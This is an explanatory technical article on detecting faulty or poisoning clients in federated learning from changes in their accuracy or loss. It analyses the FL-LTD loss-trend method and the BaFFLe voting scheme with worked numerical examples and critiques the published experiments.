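# Detecting anomalous clients in federated learning from sudden changes in accuracy or loss, and suspending them temporarily

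## What the server can see of a client's performance

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, without collecting the data in one place. The owners, called clients, may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only its update, the resulting change to the model's parameters, to a central server that coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and Google has since used it for the Android keyboard Gboard and other products.

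Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot directly check whether a hospital has mislabelled its scans or somebody has tampered with a phone. It can sometimes obtain a number for how well a model performs, either accuracy (the share of predictions that are right) or loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). A performance reading is one such value, for one client or for the shared model, at one point in training. A reading that suddenly worsens may point to a faulty or hostile client, and several systems respond by temporarily cutting that client's influence. How well this can work depends heavily on who takes the reading and what earlier readings are available for comparison.

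### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into five steps. The server selects some of the available clients; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. The selected clients download the server's current shared model, called the global model, and train it further on their local data. The server then collects and combines their updates, and applies the result to the global model.

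The usual way of combining is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed and which, with its variants, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, still count among the most popular algorithms in real deployments. The server takes a weighted average of the clients' models, and each client's weight is its share of the training examples:

new global model = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

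Here nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, n is the total over the clients taking part, and wₖ is client k's model after local training.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, w, which starts at 0, and three hospitals take part. Hospital A holds 100 records, B holds 300 and C holds 600. The best-fitting value of w is 4 for A's records, 2 for B's and 1 for C's. Let each hospital's loss be the squared distance between w and its own best value, so the losses start at 16, 4 and 1. Local training moves w halfway to the hospital's best value, so A returns 2, B returns 1 and C returns 0.5. The server computes 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. At this new value, the three losses fall to 10.24, 1.44 and 0.04.

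### Non-IID data

The hospitals in the example favour different values of w because their patients differ. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Client data in federated learning are almost always non-IID. In *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, Alhawas and Rassam (2026) give the example of hospitals, which differ in their patients' demographics and illnesses and in the quality of their records. Avent and colleagues list several forms the differences can take. People can write the same word with different slants, and some labels occur only in certain regions. The same label can also go with very different inputs, such as photographs of parked cars with and without snow. Two people might finish the same sentence differently, so one input can have different labels. Clients also hold very different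 amounts of data.

An honest client's loss can therefore rise sharply while the average loss falls, as later rounds of the example show. The next rounds take w to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.5, and it settles towards 1.6. The average loss over all records falls every time, from 3.40 at the start to 1.00 after two rounds and 0.88 after three. But hospital C's own loss quadruples in the third round, from 0.04 to 0.16, on its way to 0.36, although all three hospitals are honest and all their equipment works. Hospital A ends up with a loss of 5.76, which is 36 times B's, only because it is small and unusual.

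### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal private data even though the data stay on the client's device. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that for a simple word-counting model, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Secure aggregation is a protocol that addresses this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates, not the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version.

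Clients hide their updates by adding or subtracting random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating such protocols, explains this with two clients, one of which adds a mask to its numbers while the other subtracts the same mask. With more clients, every pair shares a mask. In the first round of the hospital example, the weighted contributions are 0.2 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.3 from C. Suppose A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 5, and the first client in each pair adds the mask while the second subtracts it. A then sends 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2, B sends 0.3 − 7 + 5 = −1.7, and C sends 0.3 − 4 − 5 = −8.7. The server can't tell a client's contribution from any one of these numbers alone, but their sum is 0.8, as before.

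In practice, the clients derive the masks from exchanged cryptographic keys and work with whole numbers in a fixed range, so a masked value reveals nothing. If a client drops out midway, its masks no longer cancel. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes the standard fix, in which the remaining clients hold pieces of the missing client's key that the server uses to remove the leftover masks. Pairing every client with every other also takes a lot of resources, and *DisAgg* (2026) describes how a later version reduced this by pairing each client with only a limited number of neighbours.

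Google has run secure aggregation in production for Gboard language models and for text selection on Android. Its newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), has a similar purpose but works differently. Phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of server hardware whose software outsiders can verify. The operator can see which uploads go into which round but not what they contain, and receives only the results that a published program releases. That program could presumably include a test of individual clients, but the test would have to be in place before the phones upload anything.

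### Where a reading comes from

The server can get performance data with the least extra work from the client itself, which already computes a loss during training and can send it with the update. Loss-trend detection, the subject of the next section, relies on such reports. What the loss reflects depends on when the client measures it. Loss on the global model as it arrives reflects all clients' updates from earlier rounds, whereas loss after local training reflects how well the client has fitted its own data. In either case the client can lie, because nothing ties the reported number to the update. An attacker can train honestly, report the true loss and then send a different update. Under secure aggregation, a client can still report its loss separately in the clear, but this reveals information about a single client, which is the kind of disclosure the protocol is meant to prevent, and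 the server can't see the client's update to check the loss against it. If the clients mask their losses too, the server sees only an average.

Alternatively, the server can test each client's model on its own data. A client cannot directly falsify the result, but it can design a model that does well on the test and misbehaves elsewhere. An honest client will also score badly if its patients are very different from those in the server's test data. The server also needs suitable data, which *SAFELearning* (2021) notes it does not necessarily have. Ordinary secure aggregation makes this kind of test impossible because the server has no individual models to load. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists inspecting local updates as something a server can do only without secure aggregation.

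Other clients can test the models instead. Their data are likely to be far more varied than the server's, and the server doesn't need to collect them. But testers can misreport their results. A group of attackers could rate one another's models highly and honest clients' models poorly, and even honest testers will disagree where their data differ. Sending a client's model to its peers also exposes it to more parties than sending it to the server alone, so this method is also incompatible with secure aggregation unless the peers receive the combined model instead.

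The remaining option is to test only the global model. The server already holds this model, so the test works under secure aggregation. Clients can falsify the result directly if they run the test and report back, but not if the server runs it on its own data. However, if the global model gets worse after a round with ten clients, the server cannot tell from this test which of them was responsible.

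A global reading can also fail to reveal a crude attack early in training. If A sends 20 instead of 2 in the first round of the hospital example, the combined value becomes 2.6 instead of 0.8, but the average loss still falls from 3.40 to 1.84 because the starting point was so poor. A rule that responds only to a rise in loss would not detect the attack. If A does the same once w has settled at 1.6, the average loss jumps from 0.84 to about 3.80.

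### What makes a reading jump

Most of the literature focuses on poisoning as the cause, meaning that a client sends updates, or trains on data, intended to damage the global model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Raj P V and colleagues separate data poisoning, such as swapping the labels on training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker manipulates the learning process or the update itself. Untargeted attacks reduce overall performance, so they are more likely to show in accuracy or loss. A backdoor appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker, such as images with a certain mark, and Alhawas and Rassam describe such attacks as leaving validation performance otherwise unchanged. Avent and colleagues likewise warn that neither global accuracy nor each client's accuracy may be enough to reveal a backdoor. Normal accuracy and loss are therefore weak evidence that a client is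 not poisoning the model.

Non-malicious faults can produce the same jump. A software error may invert the pixels of every image before training, or a user may tap the wrong button and mislabel an example. A low-resolution camera can also supply images that the software has enlarged. Avent and colleagues consider such faults generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. They are also hard to diagnose from the server, because an engineer would normally find an inverted image by looking at it, and nobody at the server is allowed to view the clients' images.

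A client's loss can also rise because its data have really changed, for example when winter arrives, a hospital opens a new ward, or a phone's owner starts writing in another language. The model has not yet been trained on such data, and they may be the data that would improve it most.

Some jumps in measured accuracy are noise. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and is tested on 100 randomly drawn examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A rule that flagged any fall of five points or more would therefore flag roughly one comparison in seven even if the model had not changed. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of a single measurement shrinks to 0.3 points and the problem nearly disappears, but few clients, and not every server, can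 set aside that many labelled examples for testing. Reusing the same examples every round removes part of the noise, but the model is then never tested on any others.

Accuracy and loss change a lot early in training because the model is learning. In the example, Hospital B's loss fell by 64 percent in the first round, so a threshold that suits round 200 may be useless in round 2.

### How much history there is

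To detect a sudden change, the server needs earlier readings from the same client. The two main forms of federated learning differ sharply in how many of these readings the server has. Cross-silo projects join organisations such as hospitals or banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives their usual size as two to a hundred clients and assumes that each client stays for the whole of training. After 50 rounds, the server can have 50 consecutive readings from every hospital, and a jump in round 51 stands out against them.

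Cross-device projects use phones or other small devices, and most sample only some of them in each round. If ten of 1,000 phones are drawn at random each round, a given phone appears about once in 100 rounds and has a 37 percent chance of missing any particular stretch of 100. Between its appearances, the server updates the global model about 100 times on average. If the phone last reported a loss of 2.0 and honest training would since have brought that down to 0.9, a report of 1.5 looks like an improvement on the stale earlier reading when it ought to cause concern. The server can instead compare the phone with others in the same round, but those clients have different data.

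Selection is rarely so even in practice. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) says that battery level, usage habits and network conditions lead some clients to take part much more often than others, in patterns the server may not know. Real populations are also far larger than 1,000. In the older Google system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues used as their baseline, each round of training an English keyboard model used 6,500 devices, and a device could contribute only once every 144 hours. Each device could therefore appear at most eight times in 5,000 rounds, with appearances at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system reduced the maximum to three appearances, at least 1,822 rounds apart, because fewer and more widely spaced contributions from each device are better for privacy. For a Japanese model on the older system, 8.5 million devices contributed over 3,000 rounds, an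 average of little more than two appearances each.

The server may not even have a client record to attach the readings to. Avent and colleagues write that in the cross-device setting, the system does not address clients by any identifier, and each client will probably take part only once per task. Rules based on a client's own history are therefore suited mainly to the cross-silo setting, or to small and stable groups of devices.

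### Responses and errors

A server must identify an abnormal client before it can act against it. Early defences mostly limited the damage from a few bad updates, for example by taking a kind of median instead of an average, without identifying who sent them. In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) distinguished tolerating bad updates from identifying their senders, and argued that blanket tolerance harms honest clients. Their detector examined model parameters, whereas the systems covered here use accuracy or loss, but their reasons for identifying clients still apply. An operator may want to report an abnormal client, stop sending it the model or withhold its reward.

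A server that has raised a flag, i.e. judged a client or a round to be anomalous, can respond in four ways. It can discard the round by throwing away the combined update and keeping the previous global model. This works with secure aggregation because the server doesn't need to identify the anomalous client, but the honest clients in the round lose their work as well. The server can also down-weight the client, which keeps it in the round but gives its update less influence. It can suspend the client, which removes all of its influence for a limited time, after which it may return. Finally, it can block the client permanently.

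The effect of a suspension depends on how often the client would have taken part. A hospital that joins every round loses five contributions in a five-round suspension. One of the 1,000 phones above would have a 95 percent chance of sitting out those five rounds anyway, so the suspension has almost no effect unless the server counts only the rounds the phone would have joined.

The miss rate is the share of hostile or faulty clients that a detector fails to flag. The false flag rate is the share of honest, working clients that it flags, or the share of clean rounds if it flags whole rounds instead of clients. Tightening the threshold normally lowers the miss rate and raises the false flag rate, and uneven data make this trade-off worse (see the section on honest clients flagged by mistake).

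A detector with a low false flag rate can still flag many honest clients. If five of 100 clients are attackers, a detector with a miss rate of 20 percent and a false flag rate of 5 percent will flag, on average, four attackers and nearly five honest clients. The risk also accumulates over rounds. A hospital with a 1 percent risk of a false flag in each round has a 63 percent chance of at least one in 100 rounds, if the errors are independent. Published rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they count clients, rounds or whole training runs.

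## A jump in the loss a client reports: FL-LTD, 2026

Federated Learning with Loss Trend Detection (FL-LTD) is used to find malicious or unreliable clients from only the training losses they report. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) proposed it in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* as a lightweight method that does not require analysing clients' updates or keeping test data on the server. The server compares each client's reported loss with its loss from the previous round. If the loss has changed too much, or hardly at all, the server gives that client's updates less weight for a few rounds.

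Talukder and Islam (2022) had already used training losses to set clients' weights in FedASL, but to handle uneven data rather than attackers. FL-LTD tracks how each client's loss changes over time, and its penalty expires.

### The two conditions for a flag

In each round, a client trains the global model on its own data and returns its update together with its average training loss, ℓₜ. The server then computes

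relative change = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / (ℓₜ₋₁ + ε)

where ℓₜ₋₁ is the loss from the round before and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a fall in the loss counts in the same way as a rise.

The server flags the client for a spike if the relative change in its reported loss exceeds an upper threshold. It flags the client for stagnation if the relative change is below a lower threshold and the loss is still above a set minimum. Bhaskar and colleagues treat a spike as a possible sign of poisoning, and stagnation as a possible sign that the client isn't really training. They added the minimum because the loss of a well-trained model barely changes, so the server would otherwise flag every client that had finished learning.

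Bhaskar and colleagues describe their setting as cross-device, but the formula requires the same client's report from the previous round, which a rarely selected phone cannot supply. Their experiment had only five clients.

### The counter and the reduced weight

When the server flags a client, it sets that client's counter to a fixed number, M. In each later round without a new flag, the counter drops by one until it reaches zero. A client whose counter is above zero has a reduced weight, somewhere between 0 and 1, and every other client has a weight of 1. The server combines the updates as follows:

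new global model = old global model + Σ (aᵢ × uᵢ) / Σ aᵢ

Here uᵢ is client i's update and aᵢ is its weight. The client reports its loss with the update, so the penalty applies in the same round as the jump.

Unlike federated averaging, this formula ignores the sizes of the clients' datasets. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) also leaves sample counts out of the average for security, because a server cannot easily check the counts clients report.

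Bhaskar and colleagues don't publish the values they used for the two thresholds, the minimum loss, the reduced weight or M, so the examples below use assumed values: a spike threshold of 0.4, a stagnation threshold of 0.01, a minimum loss of 0.2, a reduced weight of 0.2 and M = 3. Suppose a client's loss has been falling slowly and was 0.82 in round 8. It jumps in round 10 and returns to its earlier level in round 11.

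| Round | Reported loss | Relative change | Flag | Counter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.02 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.75 | spike | 3 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.43 | spike | 3 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.03 | none | 2 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 0.76 | 0.03 | none | 1 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.74 | 0.03 | none | 0 | 1 |

If this is one of five clients and the other four have no flag, its share of the average falls from 20 percent to 0.2 / 4.2, or about 4.8 percent. The share of each other client rises to about 23.8 percent.

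Bhaskar and colleagues added the counter to handle attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour. It helps when an attacker sends a harmful update in a round where its loss looks normal, provided that the attacker was flagged within the last few rounds. If every harmful update comes with a spike in loss, the flag alone reduces the update's weight and the counter adds nothing.

### Harmless changes that look like spikes

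The server flagged the client in the table a second time because its loss recovered from 1.40 to 0.80. This relative change of 0.43 reset the counter and added a round to the penalty. With a threshold of 0.4, this happens whenever a loss rises by more than two-thirds and then returns to its old level in one step. A client with a lasting fault, whose loss jumped to 1.40 and then fell slowly to 1.37, 1.34 and 1.31, would have been flagged only once and would have regained its full weight in round 13, a round earlier than the client that recovered at once. The server restores a client's weight once its loss stops changing sharply, whatever level the loss has reached.

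Honest clients also report large changes in loss early in training. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30. If one round of training lowers this to 1.30, the relative change is 0.43 and the server flags the client. If the server flags all five clients, the average stays the same because their weights all drop from 1 to 0.2. But if four honest clients learn quickly and drop to 0.2 while an attacker reports a gentle decline and keeps its weight of 1, the attacker's share of the average rises from 20 percent to 1 / 1.8, or about 56 percent. The algorithm Bhaskar and colleagues give has no exemption for early rounds.

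Late in training, losses are so small that even a slight increase can be a large relative change. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 hardly affects the model's predictions, yet the relative change is 1.5, twice as large as the jump in the table. The minimum loss doesn't prevent this because it applies only to stagnation. Applying it to spikes as well would be an easy fix. A larger ε would also work. With ε = 0.1, the same rise would give a relative change of 0.25, and the server would not flag it.

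Raising the threshold solves only part of this. A loss cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so with a threshold of 1 the server would no longer flag clients for recovering or learning fast. However, it would miss any rise that less than doubled the loss, and it would still flag the rise from 0.02 to 0.05. A signed change, with separate limits for rises and falls, would work better. Bhaskar and colleagues leave adaptive thresholds to future work.

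Because the server compares a client's loss only with the previous round's, it can also miss a large deterioration that happens gradually. A loss that rises by 30 percent a round goes from 0.80 to 1.04, 1.35, 1.76 and 2.28, nearly tripling in four rounds without being flagged.

A real rise in an honest client's loss may be a reason to give it more influence. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies q-fair federated learning, in which clients multiply their updates by their loss raised to the power q so that the global model improves for the clients it serves worst. With q = 1, the client whose loss rose from 0.80 to 1.40 would multiply its update by 1.75 times as much as before, while FL-LTD would cut its weight to a fifth.

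### Stagnation as a sign of free-riding

A free-rider is a client that wants the finished model but contributes nothing to it. In the simplest method, which *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) calls plain free-riding, the client returns the global model exactly as it received it. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training still converges on average to the model the honest clients would have produced. A server can easily spot an unchanged model, so the paper also studies a disguised version in which the free-rider adds random noise that resembles the normal variation of training.

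The stagnation condition can miss a client that doesn't train. It assumes that such a client will report an unchanging loss, but the loss often changes because the other clients go on improving the model. Suppose that in the hospital example of the previous section, hospital A returns the model's single parameter, w, unchanged every round while B and C train as before, and the server uses ordinary federated averaging. Then w goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.93 and 1.11. If A measures its loss on the model it receives, it gets 16, 11.56, 9.42 and 8.34. The loss falls by 28, 18 and 11 percent, so A's reports show no stagnation even though A never trains.

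A free-rider may also have no data, in which case it must make up the loss it reports. Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024), in *FRIDA*, call this type anonymous, as opposed to selfish free-riders, who could train but choose not to. The stagnation condition would catch an anonymous free-rider that sent the same loss every round, but it could just as easily send one that slowly falls.

Honest clients do stagnate, however, because a client with unusual data may be left with a high loss that no longer changes once the model has settled. With FL-LTD's equal weights and no flags, the three hospitals would bring w to about 2.33, where the losses are 2.78 for A, 0.11 for B and 1.78 for C. Only B's loss is below the assumed minimum of 0.2, so the server would flag A and C, although both are still training as before. B's share of the average would then jump from a third to 71 percent. That moves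 w towards B's best value, and in the next round B's loss roughly halves, from 0.11 to 0.06, which counts as a spike. The flags would then shift from client to client even though none of them had done anything wrong.

To check that clients have trained, Recasens and colleagues use evidence that is harder to fake than a self-reported loss. The server sends every client a small set of examples, 100 by default, to include in its training. It then tests the returned models on those examples, and models from clients that did not train on them tend to have a higher loss. None of the existing detection methods in their overview relies on the trend of a self-reported loss.

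Nakamura instead asks clients for a record of which parameters changed most often during local training. The server works out what record a client would produce by merely imitating earlier global models, then looks for clients whose records match. Here too, the client can forge the record it supplies, but the server has something to compare it with. Nakamura focused especially on clients that train honestly at first and stop later. An older method that added up the records over all rounds often missed these clients because their early honest rounds masked the later dishonest ones. FL-LTD avoids that particular problem by comparing only two rounds at a time.

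### The experiment

Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits, which they divided unevenly among five clients. Each client made one pass over its data per round, for 20 rounds. After a warm-up phase, one malicious client began to alter the loss it reported while still taking part in the averaging. The final test accuracy was 0.41 for federated averaging without a defence and 0.84 for FL-LTD.

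The attack as described cannot have caused that gap. Federated averaging, as McMahan and colleagues published it, does not collect losses from clients. If the malicious client had trained honestly and lied only about its loss, the lie would not have affected the undefended model. The client must therefore have sent harmful updates as well, unless something else differed between the two runs. Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain this. They write that the attack does not modify gradients directly (a gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that a client computes from its data), but their description of attackers also includes clients that manipulate their training behaviour.

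One possible explanation is that they altered the loss inside the training code. Multiplying the loss by ten before the client computes its gradients would make the gradients ten times larger, and steps of that size can ruin a model. The same change would then distort both the loss the client reports and the update it sends. This is a guess, but if it is right, the test was easy, because every harmful update came with a conspicuous loss.

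A false loss report can do damage by itself if the server acts on it. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes a method in which the server asks a sample of candidates for their current loss and trains with those that report the highest, so a client that exaggerates its loss would be chosen more often. Loss manipulation is a real attack against that system, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not use that system for comparison.

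An accuracy of 0.84 is also hard to judge because Bhaskar and colleagues report no run without an attacker. The remaining errors could be due to the attack, the uneven data or stopping after 20 rounds. MNIST is an easy task by current standards. Sun and colleagues obtained between 93.8 and 96.4 percent on it without an attack, using eight methods on moderately uneven data. But very uneven data slow training considerably, so 20 rounds may have been too few. When McMahan and colleagues split MNIST among 100 clients so that most had only two different digits, a simple network needed 380 rounds to reach 97 percent with all clients taking part, compared with 70 when they shuffled the data.

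The experiment compares FL-LTD only with undefended averaging. Many defences, some of them simple, need no reported losses. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. In experiments by Sun and colleagues with four attackers among 14 participants, Krum retained 90 percent accuracy on MNIST when the attackers reversed the direction of their updates, but only 64 percent under a subtler attack. The set-up was different, so these figures can't be compared directly with 0.84. They suggest, however, that a defence that ignored the losses might also have protected the five-client model. Without such a comparison, the experiment cannot show that the loss reports were needed.

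Bhaskar and colleagues' results support the claim that FL-LTD can limit the damage from one attacker among five when the attacker's reported loss jumps about. That is much narrower than their claim that monitoring the loss is "sufficient for detecting malicious behavior in federated learning". They give neither a miss rate nor a false flag rate, so a reader can't tell how often FL-LTD reduced the weight of the four honest clients. They also don't report the accuracy of a version without the counter, or the spread over repeated runs. The paper omits the threshold values too, so nobody could reproduce the result exactly from it.

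### What a self-reported loss is worth

An attacker who knows how FL-LTD works can easily avoid detection. It could report a loss of 2.30 in the first round and 5 percent less in each round after that, reaching 0.87 in round 20. The relative change is always 0.05, far from both assumed thresholds, and the attacker can send any update it likes. It doesn't need to know the exact thresholds, because honest clients produce similar loss curves and a usable threshold has to let them through.

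The detector is more useful against clients that have no reason to lie about their loss. If a hospital's software starts inverting its images, the hospital will unknowingly train on them and report a real jump in loss. Bhaskar and colleagues include unreliable clients among their targets, but they tested only a malicious one. Even when clients report honestly, a fault makes the loss jump only when it begins, so a client whose data has been bad since the first round may show a smooth loss curve throughout training.

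Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, also use reported losses, but they assume that a hostile client may send any loss and any gradient. Their server first makes a trial step with the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients, which reply with their loss and gradient for that model. It then lowers a client's weight in proportion to the reported loss and raises it according to how well the client's first gradient agrees with the weighted total of the new ones. Each weight is capped, and only a fixed number of clients can have a weight above zero. A client that reports a loss of zero avoids the reduction for loss, but its weight still depends on how well its gradient agrees with that total. The method requires a second exchange of messages in every round, and the server must inspect the gradients,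 which FL-LTD was designed to avoid.

Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to let a client show that its loss on the global model is below a threshold without revealing the loss or anything else. On MNIST, a client took less than half a second to produce a proof, and the server took about a third of a second to check it. But they acknowledge that their current version checks only the comparison with the threshold, not the calculation of the loss, so a client could presumably invent a low number and prove that it is low. Proving every step of running the model would be much more demanding, and it still would not show that the client's data are genuine or that its update came from the same training. FL-LTD would also need a proof about the change in loss between two rounds, not about a single value.

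A server with a few labelled examples of its own could check whether the reported losses are plausible. Sun and colleagues give the server 20 trusted examples per class, which it uses to estimate a client's mix of classes and approximate loss from the update alone. They use these estimates to set the size of the training step, but the same estimates could in principle expose a client whose reported loss doesn't fit its update. The method assumes that clients differ only in how much of each class they have.

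Bhaskar and colleagues call FL-LTD privacy-preserving because the server doesn't analyse gradients. But the server still receives every client's update in readable form, since it has to multiply each update by that client's weight, and an update reveals much the same information as a gradient. Secure aggregation would hide the updates, but Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining it with FL-LTD to future work. If the server told clients to apply the weights themselves before masking their updates, a malicious client could ignore the instruction. The loss report also leaks a little information. Commey and colleagues warn that even a single loss or accuracy value may help somebody infer things about a client's data, and Sun and colleagues mention avoiding a separate loss report as a privacy advantage of the systems they study.

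### From a reduced weight to a suspension

FL-LTD reduces a flagged client's weight instead of suspending the client. Bhaskar and colleagues present this as an advantage, and their definition requires the reduced weight to be greater than zero. A flagged client therefore keeps some influence, and it can partly control how much. In the example with five clients, the penalty divides a flagged client's influence by 4.2. An attacker can restore its original effect on the global model by multiplying its update by 4.2, because FL-LTD never checks the size of an update.

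Setting the weight to zero would turn the penalty into a suspension of M rounds, or longer if new flags reset the counter. An attacker could no longer offset the penalty by sending a larger update, because the update would be multiplied by zero. Recovery would work as before, since the counter depends on the reported losses and not on the updates. But the suspended client would have to keep receiving the model and reporting its loss, and an attacker could still shorten its suspension by reporting smooth loss values.

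The server would also need a rule for rounds in which it flags every client. If they all get a reduced weight of 0.2, the weighted average stays the same, as in the early-training example above, but if they all get a weight of zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The natural solution is to keep the old global model for that round. However, if fast early learning is enough to trigger a flag, the server could discard the updates from the first rounds, when training is most productive.

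False flags would also do more harm, because a wrongly flagged client that still makes up 4.8 percent of the average would lose its remaining influence on the model at zero. If each of five clients held two of the ten digits, repeatedly suspending one of them would leave the model with no examples of two digits, which make up a fifth of the test images. The stagnation condition could cause this, since it can flag an honest client for as long as its loss stays high and steady.

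Neither version punishes free-riders much, because they want the finished model and have no interest in influencing it. Discounting their updates does help the honest clients, whose updates then count for more and move the model faster. To deter a free-rider, the server would have to stop sending it the model, but then the client could no longer regain its place by training on that model and reporting a loss.

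## A jump in the errors on single classes: BaFFLe, 2020

Under FL-LTD, a client reports its own loss and can lie about it. In BaFFLe (Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning), the server instead sends the new global model after each round to a few randomly chosen clients, who test it on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) designed the method to work with secure aggregation, so nobody inspects a single client's update. The voters check the errors on each class separately, because a backdoor can damage one class while overall accuracy hardly changes.

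### Why overall accuracy can stay level

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the old model gets ten images of every class wrong, for an accuracy of 90 percent. An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model label certain cars as birds, and the new model gets 30 of the 100 cars wrong. In the same round, ordinary training lowers the errors on each of the other nine classes from ten to eight. The errors on cars have tripled, but total errors rise only from 100 to 102, so accuracy falls only from 90 to 89.8 percent.

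BaFFLe measures two kinds of error for each class. The source-focused error is the number of images of that class that get a wrong label, divided by the number of all test images. The target-focused error is the number of images that the model wrongly assigns to the class, divided by the same total. In the example, the source-focused error for cars rises from 1 to 3 percent. If the number of images wrongly labelled as birds also rises from ten to 30, the target-focused error for birds rises by the same amount. A voter subtracts each new error from the old one, which gives 20 numbers for ten classes. If the other 18 errors each fall by 0.2 percentage points, 18 of the numbers are +0.2 and two are −2.

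The attacker in this example only wanted to affect certain cars. Andreina and colleagues expect the model to make more errors on ordinary cars as a side effect, unless the attacker trains the backdoor to preserve the model's performance on the voters' own images. They compared clean and poisoned models on a ten-class image task and found that a new backdoor tended to raise the errors on one or a few classes.

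### Comparing the change with earlier ones

A voter needs to know how much these 20 numbers normally vary, so in the main experiments the server sent each voter the new global model and the last 21 it had accepted. The voter tested all 22, calculated the 20 changes between successive old models, and compared the newest change with those.

A phone that has never taken part can also do this, because it computes the whole history at once and doesn't need the earlier reports that FL-LTD relies on. Each voter must download about 200 megabytes if the model is 10 megabytes. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes, and a client chosen again within 20 rounds would need only the models it had missed.

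To decide whether the newest change is unusual, the voter uses the Local Outlier Factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced in 2000. The factor compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbours are. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a number k. The k-distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance of point p from point o is the distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This evens out random differences between points that lie very close together.
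3. The density of p is 1 divided by its average reachability distance from its k nearest neighbours.
4. The Local Outlier Factor of p is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

A point in the middle of a tight cluster has a factor close to 1, and an isolated point has a higher one. Take four earlier points on a line, A to D, and a new point E, with k = 2:

| Point | Position | Nearest two | k-distance | Average reachability distance | Density | Factor |
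|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | C, A | 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | B, D | 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 5 | C, B | 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| E | 12 | D, C | 9 | 8 | 0.125 | 3.2 |

E lies 7 from D and 9 from C. Both distances exceed the k-distances of those points, so E's average reachability distance is 8 and its density is 0.125. Its neighbours have a density of 0.4, which is 3.2 times E's density.

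The result depends on how spread out the earlier points are. If they were at 0, 6, 9 and 15 and the new point was at 22, the new point would again be 7 away from its nearest neighbour, but its factor against those four would be only about 1.5. This suits federated learning, where the normal size of a change differs between tasks and shrinks as training goes on.

In BaFFLe, each point is one change between two successive models and has 20 coordinates instead of one. With 20 past changes, k is 10. The voter rejects the new model if the factor of the newest change is higher than the average factor of the last five accepted changes. The rule is strict, because normal variation will push some clean rounds above the recent average. Like FL-LTD, it also ignores the direction of a change, so a round in which the model suddenly learns a class it used to get wrong can look as unusual as an attack.

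### How many votes it takes

If the votes against the new model reach a threshold called the quorum, the server discards the model and starts the next round from the last accepted one. The quorum has to allow for attackers among the voters, who may approve a poisoned model or reject clean ones to stall training. With ten voters, two of them attackers, a quorum of at least three stops the attackers from rejecting a clean model by themselves, and a quorum of at most eight lets the eight honest voters reject a poisoned one.

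Honest voters also make mistakes. A client with hardly any pictures of cars cannot tell that the errors on cars have jumped. Andreina and colleagues therefore require

liars + mistaken honest voters < quorum ≤ honest voters who judge correctly

If a fifth of the eight honest voters are mistaken, the left side is 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 and the right side is 6.4, so the quorum can be four, five or six.

In BaFFLe's hardest tests, up to half of the voters failed to recognise an attack. Andreina and colleagues conclude that ten voters can include up to 3.33 liars in that case, or 3.75 if 40 percent of the honest voters are mistaken. But this calculation only requires the correct honest voters to outnumber the liars, and ignores the mistaken ones. Under the condition above, no quorum works if half the honest voters are wrong, and the system can tolerate only one liar if 40 percent are wrong.

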